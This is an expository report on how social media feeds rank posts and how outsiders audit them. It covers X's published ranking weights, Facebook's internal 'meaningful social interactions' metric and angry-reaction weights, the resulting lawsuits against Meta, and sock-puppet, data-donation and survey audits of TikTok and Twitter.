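When X released its algorithm's code in January 2026, Musk wrote, "No other social media companies do this." He admitted that the algorithm was "dumb" but said people could at least watch X improve it. Researchers interviewed for Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) were unimpressed. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called the code "redacted" and said it gave the false impression that people could use it for oversight. Ruggero Lazzaroni of the University of Graz, who simulates social media platforms to test other ways of ranking, lacked the model needed to run the code. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon wanted to see the training data, because a model trained on biased data may be biased regardless of the code around it.

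Narayanan had made a similar point about the first release. A model's behavior usually depends more on its training data than on its code. But the data record individual users' behavior on the platform, so a company can't simply publish them. Narayanan therefore considers the choice of signals and weights an essential part of transparency, which a company can disclose without releasing any code.

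In January, X left out the weights "for security reasons". The worry is that people who know the weights will write posts to exploit them. Narayanan agrees that this is a risk but doesn't think it justifies secrecy, because platforms can detect such gaming and design rankings that resist it. X published the weights seven months later, so it evidently decided the risk was acceptable.

The August release also addresses other criticisms. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which reproduces a TechCrunch report, quotes X's head of product, Keith Coleman, as saying that people can run some systems, including the ranker, "outside the company". X also introduced a page where people who post regularly can download a record of any labels it has applied to their account or posts. If their posts stop spreading, they can now check for a label, though they would still have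 to guess what they had done wrong if it was called "low quality".

Outsiders still can't confirm that the published code is the code X runs. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* by Messing found no sign that the 2023 code was fake, but genuine code can go out of date. Musk said in 2023 that X would update its algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, but the repository from that year had received two substantive updates by late 2026. Bekavac and Mayer recommend that X publish each version when it goes live and mark any code the feed no longer uses. Until X does so, a published weight is evidence of what X valued around the release date and may no longer be accurate a week later.

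### Posts A and B under the new weights

Earlier, Post A was more likely to get likes and Post B was more likely to get replies. With the 2023 weights, B ranked first. The August 2026 weights reverse the order:

| | Likes | Replies | New score | Old score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.050 | 5.0 × 0.004 = 0.020 | 0.070 | 0.104 |
| Post B | 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.020 | 5.0 × 0.008 = 0.040 | 0.060 | 0.128 |

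With the same posts and readers, the order flips when the reply weight falls below 7.5, the point at which both posts score 0.080. One expected reply used to count as much as 27 expected likes in X's ranking, and now it counts as much as 10. X didn't need any new information about what a particular user wants to make this change.

A weight reflects more than how much X values an action. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that comments in the August code indicate that the weights also depend on how common each action is. People seldom report posts, for example, so a small weight on reports would hardly affect the ranking. In 2023 the weight was about −369, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a report cancelled out a 74 percent chance of a like. The reply weight could have fallen because X values replies less, because the new model predicts more of them, or because too many of them were spam. Outsiders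 can't tell which unless X publishes its reasons or the test results for the weights it rejected.

The August formula also combines about sixty predictions, and this example uses only two. If the predicted probability that someone copies the post's link were 1 in 2,000 higher for Post B than for Post A, Post B would gain 0.010 points and the scores would be equal again.

The effect on users is harder to determine. The formula gives the same credit for a reply that thanks the author as for one that insults them, so a lower reply weight might lead to fewer arguments or fewer good discussions, or it might do very little. When Li and Gao put the new reply and quote weights into their reconstruction of X's system, the order of posts hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.995 between the old and new rankings. Posts A and B switch places because their scores were already close. In Cunningham's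 terms, this trade-off is tight. But the reconstruction predicts only likes, reposts, replies and quotes, so we can't use it to determine what happened when X put a weight of about 20 on copied links.

### Changing the formula instead of the weights

Li and Gao built their reconstruction to test whether X's formula favors posts that link to unreliable websites. They divide engagement into fast reactions (likes and reposts) and slow ones (replies and quotes). In a weighted sum, enough predicted likes can always make up for a missing reply, at a fixed exchange rate. They call this property engagement fungibility. They also prove that any scoring rule with fixed exchange rates between fast and slow engagement ranks posts in the same order as some weighted sum. Changing the weights changes the exchange rates, but it can't make replies a requirement for ranking highly.

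Their alternative is a gate that holds a post back unless the system expects it to draw enough slow engagement:

score = weighted sum × σ((slow part − θ) / *s*)

The slow part is the share of the sum that comes from replies and quotes, θ is the threshold, and *s* sets how gradually the gate opens. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the slow part equals θ.

This example uses the August weights, a threshold of 0.03 and an *s* of 0.01. Post A's slow part is 0.020, so the gate multiplies its score by 0.27, leaving 0.019. Post B's slow part is 0.040, so it keeps 73 percent of its score, or 0.044, and returns to first place. Post A would need a 29 percent chance of a like to draw level with Post B, compared with 8 percent under the plain sum.

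To test the gate, Li and Gao used 40.3 million posts about the 2024 US election. They labelled about 2 percent of these as high or low in credibility, based on ratings of the websites the posts linked to. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33 percent of interactions (replies, reposts and quotes) on low-credibility posts and 46 percent on high-credibility ones. They then trained a model to predict engagement, simulated how 2,500 posts of each kind would spread, and compared scoring rules.

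In a simulation where a typical post gets about 100 views, the gate reduced the exposure of low-credibility posts, relative to high-credibility ones, by about 38 views per post. Halving the reply weight slightly increased their relative exposure, and the August 2026 weights made no statistically clear difference. Of 2,083 other combinations of weights, 74 percent favoured low-credibility posts more than the original did. Ignoring likes and reposts had 7 percent of the gate's effect.

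Li and Gao conclude that new weights are no substitute for a new formula, which is slightly stronger than their figures support. Among weights that kept the order of posts very close to the original (a correlation of at least 0.95), the best achieved 24 percent of the gate's effect. At a correlation of 0.90, the best achieved 64 percent. A company willing to reorder its feed somewhat more could therefore get much of the benefit by changing only the weights.

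In their data, low-credibility posts received on average about a third as many views as high-credibility ones, so the gate extended a lead that mainstream sources already had. Their description of the gate as narrowing a gap between the two kinds of post could give the impression that unreliable sources were ahead.

The gate's effect also depends little on whether a post is true. Li and Gao had a language model rate the claims in 400 posts, and the gate moved the misleading ones down slightly less than the rest. They got a similar result with 851 posts that had Community Notes, which are fact-checks by X users. A false claim can draw many replies, often from people pointing out that it is false.

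If the simulation is right, X's ranking was inside the frontier, like Expedia's, and X could have reduced exposure to unreliable sources while increasing engagement. With the threshold set to 1 on the simulation's scale, the share of views going to low-credibility posts fell by 5 percent and expected engagement per view rose by 17 percent. But the engagement figure comes from the model's own predictions, and no users saw the reordered feed. X could check the result with an ordinary A/B test.

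### Weights chosen for users

Changing the weights did more in a study of Facebook. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, ask which weights would serve users best if a platform keeps the ordinary weighted sum. In their model, each action has a "value-faithfulness", which measures how much more likely people are to take it on content they value than on content they don't. The system also predicts some actions less reliably than others, often because it has fewer examples to learn from. If no action can be faked, the best weight is proportional to:

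value-faithfulness / variance of the prediction error

Suppose a "love" reaction has a faithfulness of 1 and a variance of 4, while a like has a faithfulness of 0.6 and a variance of 1. The love then gets a weight of 0.25 and the like gets 0.6. The love is the better sign that someone values a post, but the system predicts it so poorly that the like should get more than twice the weight. An auditor who found these weights in a company's code might wrongly accuse the company of preferring shallow approval.

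The model also includes content producers, who can put effort into attracting a particular action, such as by writing clickbait headlines to attract clicks. When two producers compete, each makes the same effort, so neither gains and the user sees the same ranking as before. The best weights for users therefore stay the same however easy an action is to manipulate. But producers still spend the effort, and they would be better off if the platform favoured actions that are hard to manipulate, so one set of weights can't always be best for both groups. This result depends on the effort being wasted and would not hold if competition led producers to make better content.

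Milli and colleagues tried the method on about 70 million links shared on Facebook. They used data from 2017, when the six reactions were like, love, haha, wow, sorry and angry, and Facebook gave each of the other five reactions five times the weight of a like. For each month they calculated the best weights and used them to rank the next month's links. These weights favoured loves and wows. The resulting rankings scored higher on user value than rankings with Facebook's weights or with weights chosen for faithfulness without regard to prediction error. They also contained less misinformation, as judged by Facebook's outside fact-checkers, and more links to high-quality websites, although the method used no information about either.

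The measure of value here is largely an assumption. Milli and colleagues gave each "love" reaction a value of one and valued every other reaction by how strongly it correlated with loves. An important report about a famine might attract few loves and so receive a low value, even if people were very glad to have read it. A platform could use survey answers instead. The test also reordered old links that had at least 100,000 views each, using reactions from people who had seen them in Facebook's existing feed. Nobody used a feed with the new weights, and the ranking was the same for everyone.

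The two studies differ on how much weights matter, but they changed the weights on different actions. Facebook's old formula gave an angry reaction the same credit as a love, although the two can mean opposite things, so weighting them differently could change a ranking a great deal. In the reconstruction of X, the ranking hardly depended on whether a reply was worth 10 likes or 27. A large change to one published weight can therefore affect a ranking less than a small change to another. To tell which changes matter, an auditor needs both the weights and the predictions for a large sample of real posts.

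## What internal company documents reveal

Comparing X's releases shows that the company cut the weight on replies from 13.5 to 5.0, but the releases don't explain why or include what X's tests found. Companies record their reasons and results in memos, launch notes and test reports, which outsiders rarely see. The largest public collection comes from Facebook (now Meta). Frances Haugen, a former product manager there, disclosed it in 2021, and Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues put it at more than 1,300 documents in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*. Some of the most revealing documents concern a 2018 change to Facebook's main feed, which the company had presented as giving up some engagement for users' well-being.

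### The 2018 announcement

On January 11, 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would favour posts from friends, family and groups over posts from businesses and media. Nieman Lab's *Facebook drastically changes News Feed to make it "good for people"* (2018) quotes Adam Mosseri, who then ran the feed, disclosing the trade-off for publishers. Because space was limited, people would see fewer videos and other posts from publishers, and pages whose posts drew few comments could lose the most reach.

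Zuckerberg also warned that he expected the time people spent on Facebook, and "some measures of engagement", to fall. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, published in The Wall Street Journal, that he cited research finding that passively watching video was worse for well-being than interacting with other people. Weeks later, according to Nieman Lab, he estimated that the company's changes had reduced time spent on Facebook by roughly 50 million hours a day.

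Fortune (2018) reports that he told investors the change would make Facebook more successful in the long term, because people who care about something are "willing to see ads to experience it". USA Today (2018) noted that he did not explain how Facebook would decide which interactions were meaningful.

### Points for each interaction

Facebook decided with a metric called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report on the documents, describes an internal note from December 2017 in which staff explained how they had chosen its weights in little more than a month. For the first half of 2018, they settled on these:

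| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it had at least about five different words. Hagey and Horwitz report the same points for likes, reactions, comments and reshares, but 5 points for a reply to an invitation and 30 for a significant reply.

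Facebook could then multiply the points by a number for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. If interactions between friends count in full, a post that gets 100 likes from friends earns 100 points. A post that gets 12 significant comments from strangers earns 12 × 30 × 0.3 = 108 points, whether the comments are friendly or hostile. The second post scores higher because a significant comment earns 30 times as many points as a like, which outweighs the lower multiplier for strangers.

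To set the points, staff surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful. People cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction, and many placed little value on having their posts reshared. Staff also studied experiments in which some posts received extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write. A comment that gets someone to post again is useful to Facebook even if the recipient didn't find it meaningful. The points therefore reflected both what people valued and what kept them posting, although the metric's name referred only to what people valued.

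Jenna Burrell of the research organisation Data & Society told Metz that the research looked quite limited, since the note didn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. A Facebook spokeswoman replied that a "significant amount" of internal and external research led to MSI and that the company had tested it three times on some users before launch. She also denied that it was a "sea change", saying the feed had already taken likes, comments and shares into account.

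Facebook ranked the feed to maximise meaningful social interactions (MSI), and also used MSI to judge whether changes to the feed had worked. An outsider reading the ranking code would have learned only about the first use.

### The concern about falling engagement

Internal memos and training videos describe a motive that Facebook publicised less. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and people had been writing fewer original posts for years. According to Hagey and Horwitz, the company feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether. A data scientist later wrote that teams "never really figured out why metrics declined", although they suspected that video and other professional content was part of the problem.

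A company can want both healthier users and more comments, and one change may achieve both. In a training video, an employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, then pointed out that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. Readers could not tell from the announcement which goal would take priority if the two conflicted.

Facebook's later decisions suggest that well-being was not its only goal, since it brought back video in response to a fall in visits. Metz reports that in April 2018, staff found that relying on MSI was reducing the number of people in India who used Facebook daily on Android phones. By the end of September, Facebook had identified 11 countries where it combined MSI with more video. In early 2019, the ranking team concluded that MSI "was no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions" and that ranking public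 content was a better strategy. But in some countries people use Facebook more for news than for personal connections, as the researcher Ethan Zuckerman said of Myanmar, so they may also have preferred a different mix.

Whether Facebook sacrificed users' time on the platform, as it had announced it would, depends on the measurement. Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests in August 2018, time on the platform fell as predicted, while the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. According to Metz, a research note from November 2019 credits MSI with increases throughout 2018 in daily users, revenue and the time people spent looking at their feeds. The two accounts agree that daily use grew, and they could both be right about time, since people could spend longer in the feed and less time on the rest of Facebook.

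### What staff found in the feed

The change did some of what Zuckerberg had promised. According to one memo, posts from people's close connections were more reliable than those from distant acquaintances and meant more to users. But in repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many users said the quality of their feeds had gone down.

That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that MSI was rewarding divisive posts. He cited "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed had lost traffic after the change, so he had a motive to complain. But in November a Facebook researcher checked and found that posts linking to BuzzFeed, and to 13 other popular publishers and sites, got more clicks when they had more negative comments.

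The researcher's result is a correlation, and a shocking story might attract both clicks and angry comments under any ranking. Political parties provide more direct evidence that the formula changed behaviour. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team had increased its share of negative posts from 50 to 80 percent, "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". This was the team's own estimate, and a party may prefer to blame Facebook for its tone. But the researchers heard similar complaints in Spain, Taiwan and India.

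Facebook spokesman Andy Stone replied to the Journal: "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." He said some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. Staff had made a much narrower claim in the memos, that the feed rewarded outrage. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, addressed that claim. He said any optimisation will "get exploited or taken advantage of" in some ways, and that Facebook had a team working to find and reduce such problems.

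### The fixes and their cost in MSI

That team proposed several changes. In April 2019 a data scientist suggested limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people who aren't friends or followers of the original poster. Others later focused on "downstream MSI", the part of the formula that raised a post in someone's feed if people further down a chain of reshares seemed likely to share or comment on it.

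In early tests, reducing this factor for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content. Facebook made the change for those topics in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the work, then asked Zuckerberg to extend it to other content. In an April 2020 memo, she told colleagues that he was open to testing the idea but didn't think "we could go broad". She added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

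This sentence is the closest the disclosures come to stating how much MSI the company would give up to reduce misinformation. As Stepanov reported the decision, a fix could not cause a "material" loss of MSI, however much misinformation it might prevent. But she gave no number for "material", so the memo shows that MSI took priority but not how large a loss the company would accept.

To estimate the trade-off from a rejected fix, an auditor would need to know how much the fix changed both misinformation and MSI. Hagey and Horwitz do not report both figures for this decision.

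In an undated document, Facebook staff proposed an experiment to compare several ranking changes, including the removal of downstream MSI (meaningful social interactions) from all content, and measure their effects on misinformation, inflammatory content and growth metrics such as MSI. One reason they gave for going beyond civic and health posts was that the software that recognised civic content missed much of it in many countries that Facebook considered at risk. A change limited to recognised civic posts would therefore have the least effect in the countries where the software missed the most.

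In August 2021, nearly a year and a half after Stepanov's memo, Facebook announced that it was gradually expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political content. Backstrom told the Journal that for sensitive topics such as politics, the downsides of engagement-based metrics outweighed the benefits.

### The weight of an angry reaction

Another set of documents covers a single weight from its introduction to its removal. In 2017 Facebook counted each of its five new emoji reactions as much as five likes. It told the news site Mashable that it was weighting them only "a little more than likes", according to Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, a Washington Post investigation. The weights then changed as follows:

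| Date | Angry | Love and sad |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, first revision | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

Staff had worried early on that the high weight would favour controversial posts. In 2019 data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. A proposal to lower the weight of several reactions began to circulate that July, but Facebook rejected a worldwide version at the last minute. A staff member later wrote that "the voice of caution" had won by not distinguishing between emotions. Some employees saw value in anger, and one pointed out that posts provoking it might be essential to protests against corrupt regimes.

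Facebook cut the weight on angry reactions to zero in 2020, after further research found that people consistently disliked getting them on their posts. Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing or violent content, and according to one document their activity didn't change. If that result is right, the old formula was inside the frontier, and keeping the weight in 2019 had gained Facebook no activity. The delay is therefore weak evidence that Facebook valued engagement above accuracy, since it may not have known that it could reduce misinformation without losing engagement.

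Facebook spokeswoman Dani Lever told the Post that the company was still working to understand which content creates negative experiences, including posts with "a disproportionate amount of angry reactions", so that it could show less of it. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* argues that the Post's headline and opening misled readers by focusing on anger when Facebook had raised the weight of all five emojis.

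The documents partly support that criticism. In 2020 people clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. Even with angry and love reactions worth five points each and likes worth one, angry reactions would have earned about 2.1 billion points, compared with 55 billion for loves and 63 billion for likes. Angry reactions therefore accounted for less than 2 percent of these points. They could still have mattered a lot for individual posts, because they were much more frequent on problematic ones.

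According to Metz, the July 2020 proposal records that Facebook staff had considered 0.5 as well as zero and consulted the communications department "to see if one is more externally defendable". From the documents, an outsider can learn which alternative the company considered, what happened after the change and that public relations influenced the choice. A ranking formula contains none of this, so someone reading Facebook's code in late 2020 would have found only a zero and might have assumed that the research alone had determined it.

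Test results can also show that a rule in the code doesn't work. Facebook could halve the score of a post it judged harmful, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few scored as high as a billion, and a post with half that score would still be at the top of the feed.

### From the disclosures to the courts

The 2021 disclosures also included research on teenagers. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists documents on teenagers' overall well-being on Instagram and on the decline in their engagement, so the company was studying both. The same article points out that Zuckerberg had denied to Congress that increasing the time people spend in their feeds was ever Facebook's goal. Yet the November 2019 research note counted feed time among the "critical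 ecosystem metrics". A company can track a metric without trying to raise it, so the note doesn't prove the denial false. An auditor would need to see whether teams had targets for time spent and whether they rejected changes that reduced it.

Press reports of the disclosures, starting with the Journal's, prompted an investigation by a coalition of state attorneys general. As Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, reports for the Associated Press, 29 states sued Meta in 2023. They accused it of deliberately designing features that addict children and of hiding this from the public. Private plaintiffs and school districts brought their own cases. By December 2026 these cases had produced the following outcomes:

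| Case | Outcome | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|
| A young woman against Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles | $6 million verdict; both companies appealed | The jury found both liable for harm to her mental health |
| Kentucky school district against Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube | Settlements in May 2026, terms undisclosed | No verdict |
| States against Meta, Oakland | Settlement announced in August 2026 | No verdict |

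In the Los Angeles case, the jury found that Meta designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Meta filed its notice of appeal in July, and Newsradio WFLA Orlando's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reports that YouTube is also appealing. A Los Angeles judge has refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*.

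The verdict establishes more than any memo does, because jurors reached it after hearing evidence from both sides. But they had to decide whether the companies were liable for harm to one person. They could do that without working out how much well-being a platform gave up for each extra minute of use, or whether a better ranking was available.

The Kentucky case was meant as a test for about 1,200 similar ones. Newsday reports that the Breathitt County School District had sought more than $60 million for a 15-year programme to counteract harm to students. The district settled with all four companies a few weeks before trial.

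The states' trial had lasted little more than a week when the parties settled. Mosseri, now head of Instagram, had begun to testify and had defended Meta's record on child safety, but Zuckerberg had not yet appeared. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, said that Meta had "intentionally deceived the public". That is one party's claim, and no jury ruled on it. In a statement quoted by The National (2026), Meta said the agreement built on its "long-standing efforts to empower parents and support teens".

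Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion, subject to court approval (Bracy, *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion dollar settlement*). It also promised to set a hard cap on children's daily time in its apps, stop push notifications during school hours and limit features such as "like" counts. According to The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026), 30 percent of the money depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar features and paying the same amount between them.

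An independent auditor will assess how Meta implements the features and how effective they are. The second task requires deciding what counts as effective. A time cap will probably reduce recorded use, but the auditor will need a separate measure to find out whether children sleep or feel better as a result.

### Selection, opinion and delay

Zuckerberg responded to the 2021 coverage by suggesting that the documents had been cherry-picked (CNN, 2021). A selection of documents can mislead even if every one is genuine. Haugen had worked on civic integrity, where staff look for harm, so her collection may contain more about failures than about successful changes. An outsider who reads that one test showed less misinformation can't tell whether three others showed no effect. Regulators who can demand every test of a feature have less of this problem.

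The public has also seen less than Haugen disclosed. Outside experts helped the news site Gizmodo review and redact documents before it published them, partly to protect junior employees and users. Gizmodo left out the first and third parts of a series of notes explaining the MSI metric because they contained sensitive information about Meta. The omitted parts might matter more to an audit of trade-offs than many of the documents Gizmodo published.

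Many internal documents record what an employee thought, which may differ from what the company decided. In a 2018 Facebook presentation called "Is Ranking Good?", an employee argued that ranked feeds increase use but weaken friendship. The employee's reasoning was that when software hides dull posts, people can add friends they hardly care about without making their feeds duller, and personal sharing suffers. Colleagues disagreed in the comments. The presentation is evidence that someone at Facebook had recognised a possible trade-off, but not that managers had accepted it.

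According to another document, public policy staff at Facebook usually reviewed major ranking changes and typically took an interest in the effects on politicians and political media. The document appears to be an employee's account, so an auditor would want to see the reviews themselves before concluding that political considerations had blocked a change. Stepanov's memo is stronger evidence because she was reporting a decision to the people who had to carry it out, though it is still her version of what Zuckerberg said.

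Internal documents also tend to surface late. Facebook chose the first MSI weights in December 2017, but the public learned them only in autumn 2021, after the company had revised the formula several times. An angry reaction had once been worth five likes, for example, but Facebook had already set its weight to zero before the public learned this. Gizmodo was still publishing papers from the collection in June 2023.

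## What can be learned by observing feeds from outside

Without waiting for internal documents to surface, an outsider can study a feed as it works today by recording which posts appear and in what order. Such a record contains neither the ranking weights nor the rankings the company rejected, so the auditor has to supply something to compare the feed with. The right comparison depends on how the auditor collects the data:

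| Method | What it records | Baseline | Common errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated accounts | Recommendations that follow chosen actions | A new account that doesn't take those actions | Unrealistic behaviour, chance differences between accounts |
| Data donated by users | What real people saw and did | What they would have seen without the ranking, such as a chronological feed | Unrepresentative volunteers, unclear causes |
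| Surveys about real feeds | What people think of particular posts | The same people's answers about another ranking | Aspirational answers, tiredness, effects of wording |

### Automated accounts on TikTok

In a sock-puppet audit, automated accounts imitate users, and the auditor records what the platform shows the accounts. The auditor controls everything the accounts do, so two accounts can differ in only one habit. Most such accounts follow a fixed script, such as liking every video with a certain hashtag. *AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025) instead uses accounts that learn which actions bring up a chosen kind of video.

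The auditor picks a topic and a mood, such as mental health and sadness. For each video, the software combines the written description with a transcript of the sound, and a classifier scores the text from 0 to 1 on both. The account then likes, watches, bookmarks, reposts or skips the video, and earns a reward based on the next one:

reward = 1 − (distance from the target) / √2

If the target is a score of 1 for both topic and sadness, a video that scores 0.7 and 0.6 is 0.5 away from the target and earns a reward of 0.65. The account, a simulated user, learns to steer the recommender by Q-learning. Kasirzadeh and Evans used the same method, but for their simulated recommender.

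Learning this way takes thousands of videos, and watching a thousand takes at least eight hours. A platform may also treat auditors' accounts differently from ordinary ones, and TikTok sometimes stopped these accounts from watching more videos. Le and colleagues therefore tested a simpler version that likes videos that fit the target and skips the rest. Once the account has seen at least 100 videos and liked four of the last ten, it scrolls through 50 more without liking any. A control account with a fresh feed skips every video.

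| Target | On-target videos compared with the control |
|---|---|
| Pets | 3 times as many |
| Sports | 2 times as many |
| Sad videos on any topic | No clear difference |
| Sad videos about mental health | 2 times as many after 125 videos, 3 times by the end |

Le and colleagues suspect that TikTok's system personalises by topic more than by mood. The mental health result is the most worrying, because the gap kept growing after the account stopped liking anything. But each experiment used one account, and all shared one control, so we can't tell how much two identical accounts would have differed by chance.

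The classifier adds its own errors. In a hand check of 126 videos, it got the topic right 81 percent of the time and the mood 78 percent. It caught 87 percent of the mental health videos but also flagged 26 percent of the others. With those error rates, if mental health videos tripled from 5 to 15 percent of a feed, the measured share would rise only from 29 to 35 percent. Le and colleagues required a higher confidence score in the experiments that combined topic and mood, which should reduce false alarms.

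Classifier errors can also inflate a result, because the audit uses the same classifier to decide which videos to like and to count the mental health videos in the feed. If the classifier mislabels break-up songs as mental health videos, the account will like them, TikTok will recommend more of them, and the audit will count them as mental health content.

Even without these errors, the experiment would not establish a trade-off, because an automated account has no well-being to harm and few people like every sad video they see. AutoLike is better suited to finding out how easily a feed fills with harmful material. An auditor could then investigate that material with real users.

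### Records from real users

People can donate their data by downloading their history from a platform or installing a browser extension that records their feed. Le and colleagues describe one collection from 347 TikTok users. Other researchers used this data to estimate that 30 to 50 percent of the videos TikTok delivered were personalised, and that likes and follows had the most influence.

*Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) measured how much the ranking amplified tweets with different levels of engagement. Amplification was −88 percent for tweets with no likes and −39 percent for tweets with no quotes. Likes are far more common than quotes, so a tweet with no likes is usually much less popular than one with no quotes. The difference in amplification therefore doesn't show that Twitter valued likes more than quotes.

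Alternatively, the ranking may have affected engagement rather than the reverse. Bouchaud and colleagues counted the engagement weeks after each tweet appeared. If the ranking had kept a tweet out of people's feeds, few would have had the chance to like it. To tell the two explanations apart, an auditor would need the engagement Twitter predicted before it ranked the tweet.

Donated records capture real behaviour, but people who agree to install an extension may differ from other users, and a desktop browser extension misses what participants see on their phones.

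### Asking Twitter users about their own feeds

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) combined donated feeds with a survey to find out what users wanted. The study compared revealed preferences (what people's choices suggest they want) with stated preferences (what people say they want). Its 806 participants were American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts.

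In February 2023, participants installed an extension that recorded the first ten tweets in their ranked feed while hiding them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed as a chronological baseline. They left out advertisements and showed participants both sets mixed in random order.

For every tweet, participants rated how angry, sad, anxious and happy the author seemed, and how strongly they felt each emotion themselves. They also answered yes, indifferent or no when asked whether they wanted to "be shown tweets like" it. If they considered a tweet political, they rated its leaning and said whether it was hostile to the other side and whether it made them feel better or worse about people on the left and right.

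People could take part up to four times. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), the preprint of the study, reports that participants consented to 2,504 sessions, 1,730 of which yielded usable answers. Some participants had trouble with the extension or chose not to use it, and others failed the attention checks.

These are the differences between the ranked feed and the chronological one, in standard deviations:

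| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Sadness expressed by authors | +0.22 |
| Anxiety expressed by authors | +0.23 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Sadness felt by readers | +0.09 |
| Anxiety felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Readers' view of the other side | −0.17 |
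| Readers' view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

The standard deviation measures how much participants' average answers about their chronological feeds varied. If those averages follow a normal curve, a difference of 0.47 means that a typical user's ranked feed is angrier than about 68 percent of chronological feeds. Among political tweets alone, the difference in expressed anger was 0.75 standard deviations.

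Tweets that participants didn't consider political counted as zero for partisanship and hostility. Those scores could therefore rise because the ranked feed had more political tweets, because its political tweets were more extreme, or both.

Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spend more time on the ranked feed than on the chronological one. Participants also said they wanted the ranked feed's tweets slightly more overall. The ranked feed did worse on this measure only for political tweets, so the overall average hides the loss.

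### A ranking built from users' answers

In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues built a third feed, alongside the ranked and chronological ones, from the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated. A tweet scored 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want more. The feed consisted of the ten highest-scoring tweets, with ties broken at random.

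Tweets in this feed were happier, less angry and less partisan than those in Twitter's own ranking. But the feed became less partisan almost entirely by dropping tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the two feeds. A platform that adopted this feed might please its users while showing them fewer opposing views, which would be another trade-off.

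The drawback may be avoidable. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed had much less hostile content and no more content from the reader's own side than the other two feeds. The tied tweets had the same score, so the feed still matched readers' stated preferences equally well. A larger pool of tweets might also help, since about half the tweets in this one were there only because Twitter had picked them for engagement.

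No one scrolled through the third feed, so its effect on engagement is unknown. It also used people's actual answers, whereas a platform would have to predict them for nearly every post. The study therefore shows that using people's answers would produce a noticeably different feed, but not what Twitter would have lost by doing so.

The chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline because the ranking has already influenced it. People find accounts to follow through the ranked feed, and authors learn to write posts that rank highly. Participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The data come from Twitter's 2023 system, before X adopted a ranking model based on Grok.

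### Users' values on X

A later study of X, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compared the feed with people's general values instead of their opinions about particular posts. In September and October 2024, 715 American users completed a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and installed an extension that recorded their feeds. Stanford HAI reports on the study in *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026).

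A language model identified the values expressed in each post. The researchers then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in the ranked feed. Finally, they compared the order of the amplified values with the order of each person's own, using a correlation that is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if they are reversed:

| Compared with users' own values | Correlation |
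|---|---|
| Posts from accounts they follow | 0.302 |
| Values the ranking amplifies, all users | −0.150 |
| Values the ranking amplifies, Democrats | −0.229 |
| Values the ranking amplifies, Republicans | −0.041 |

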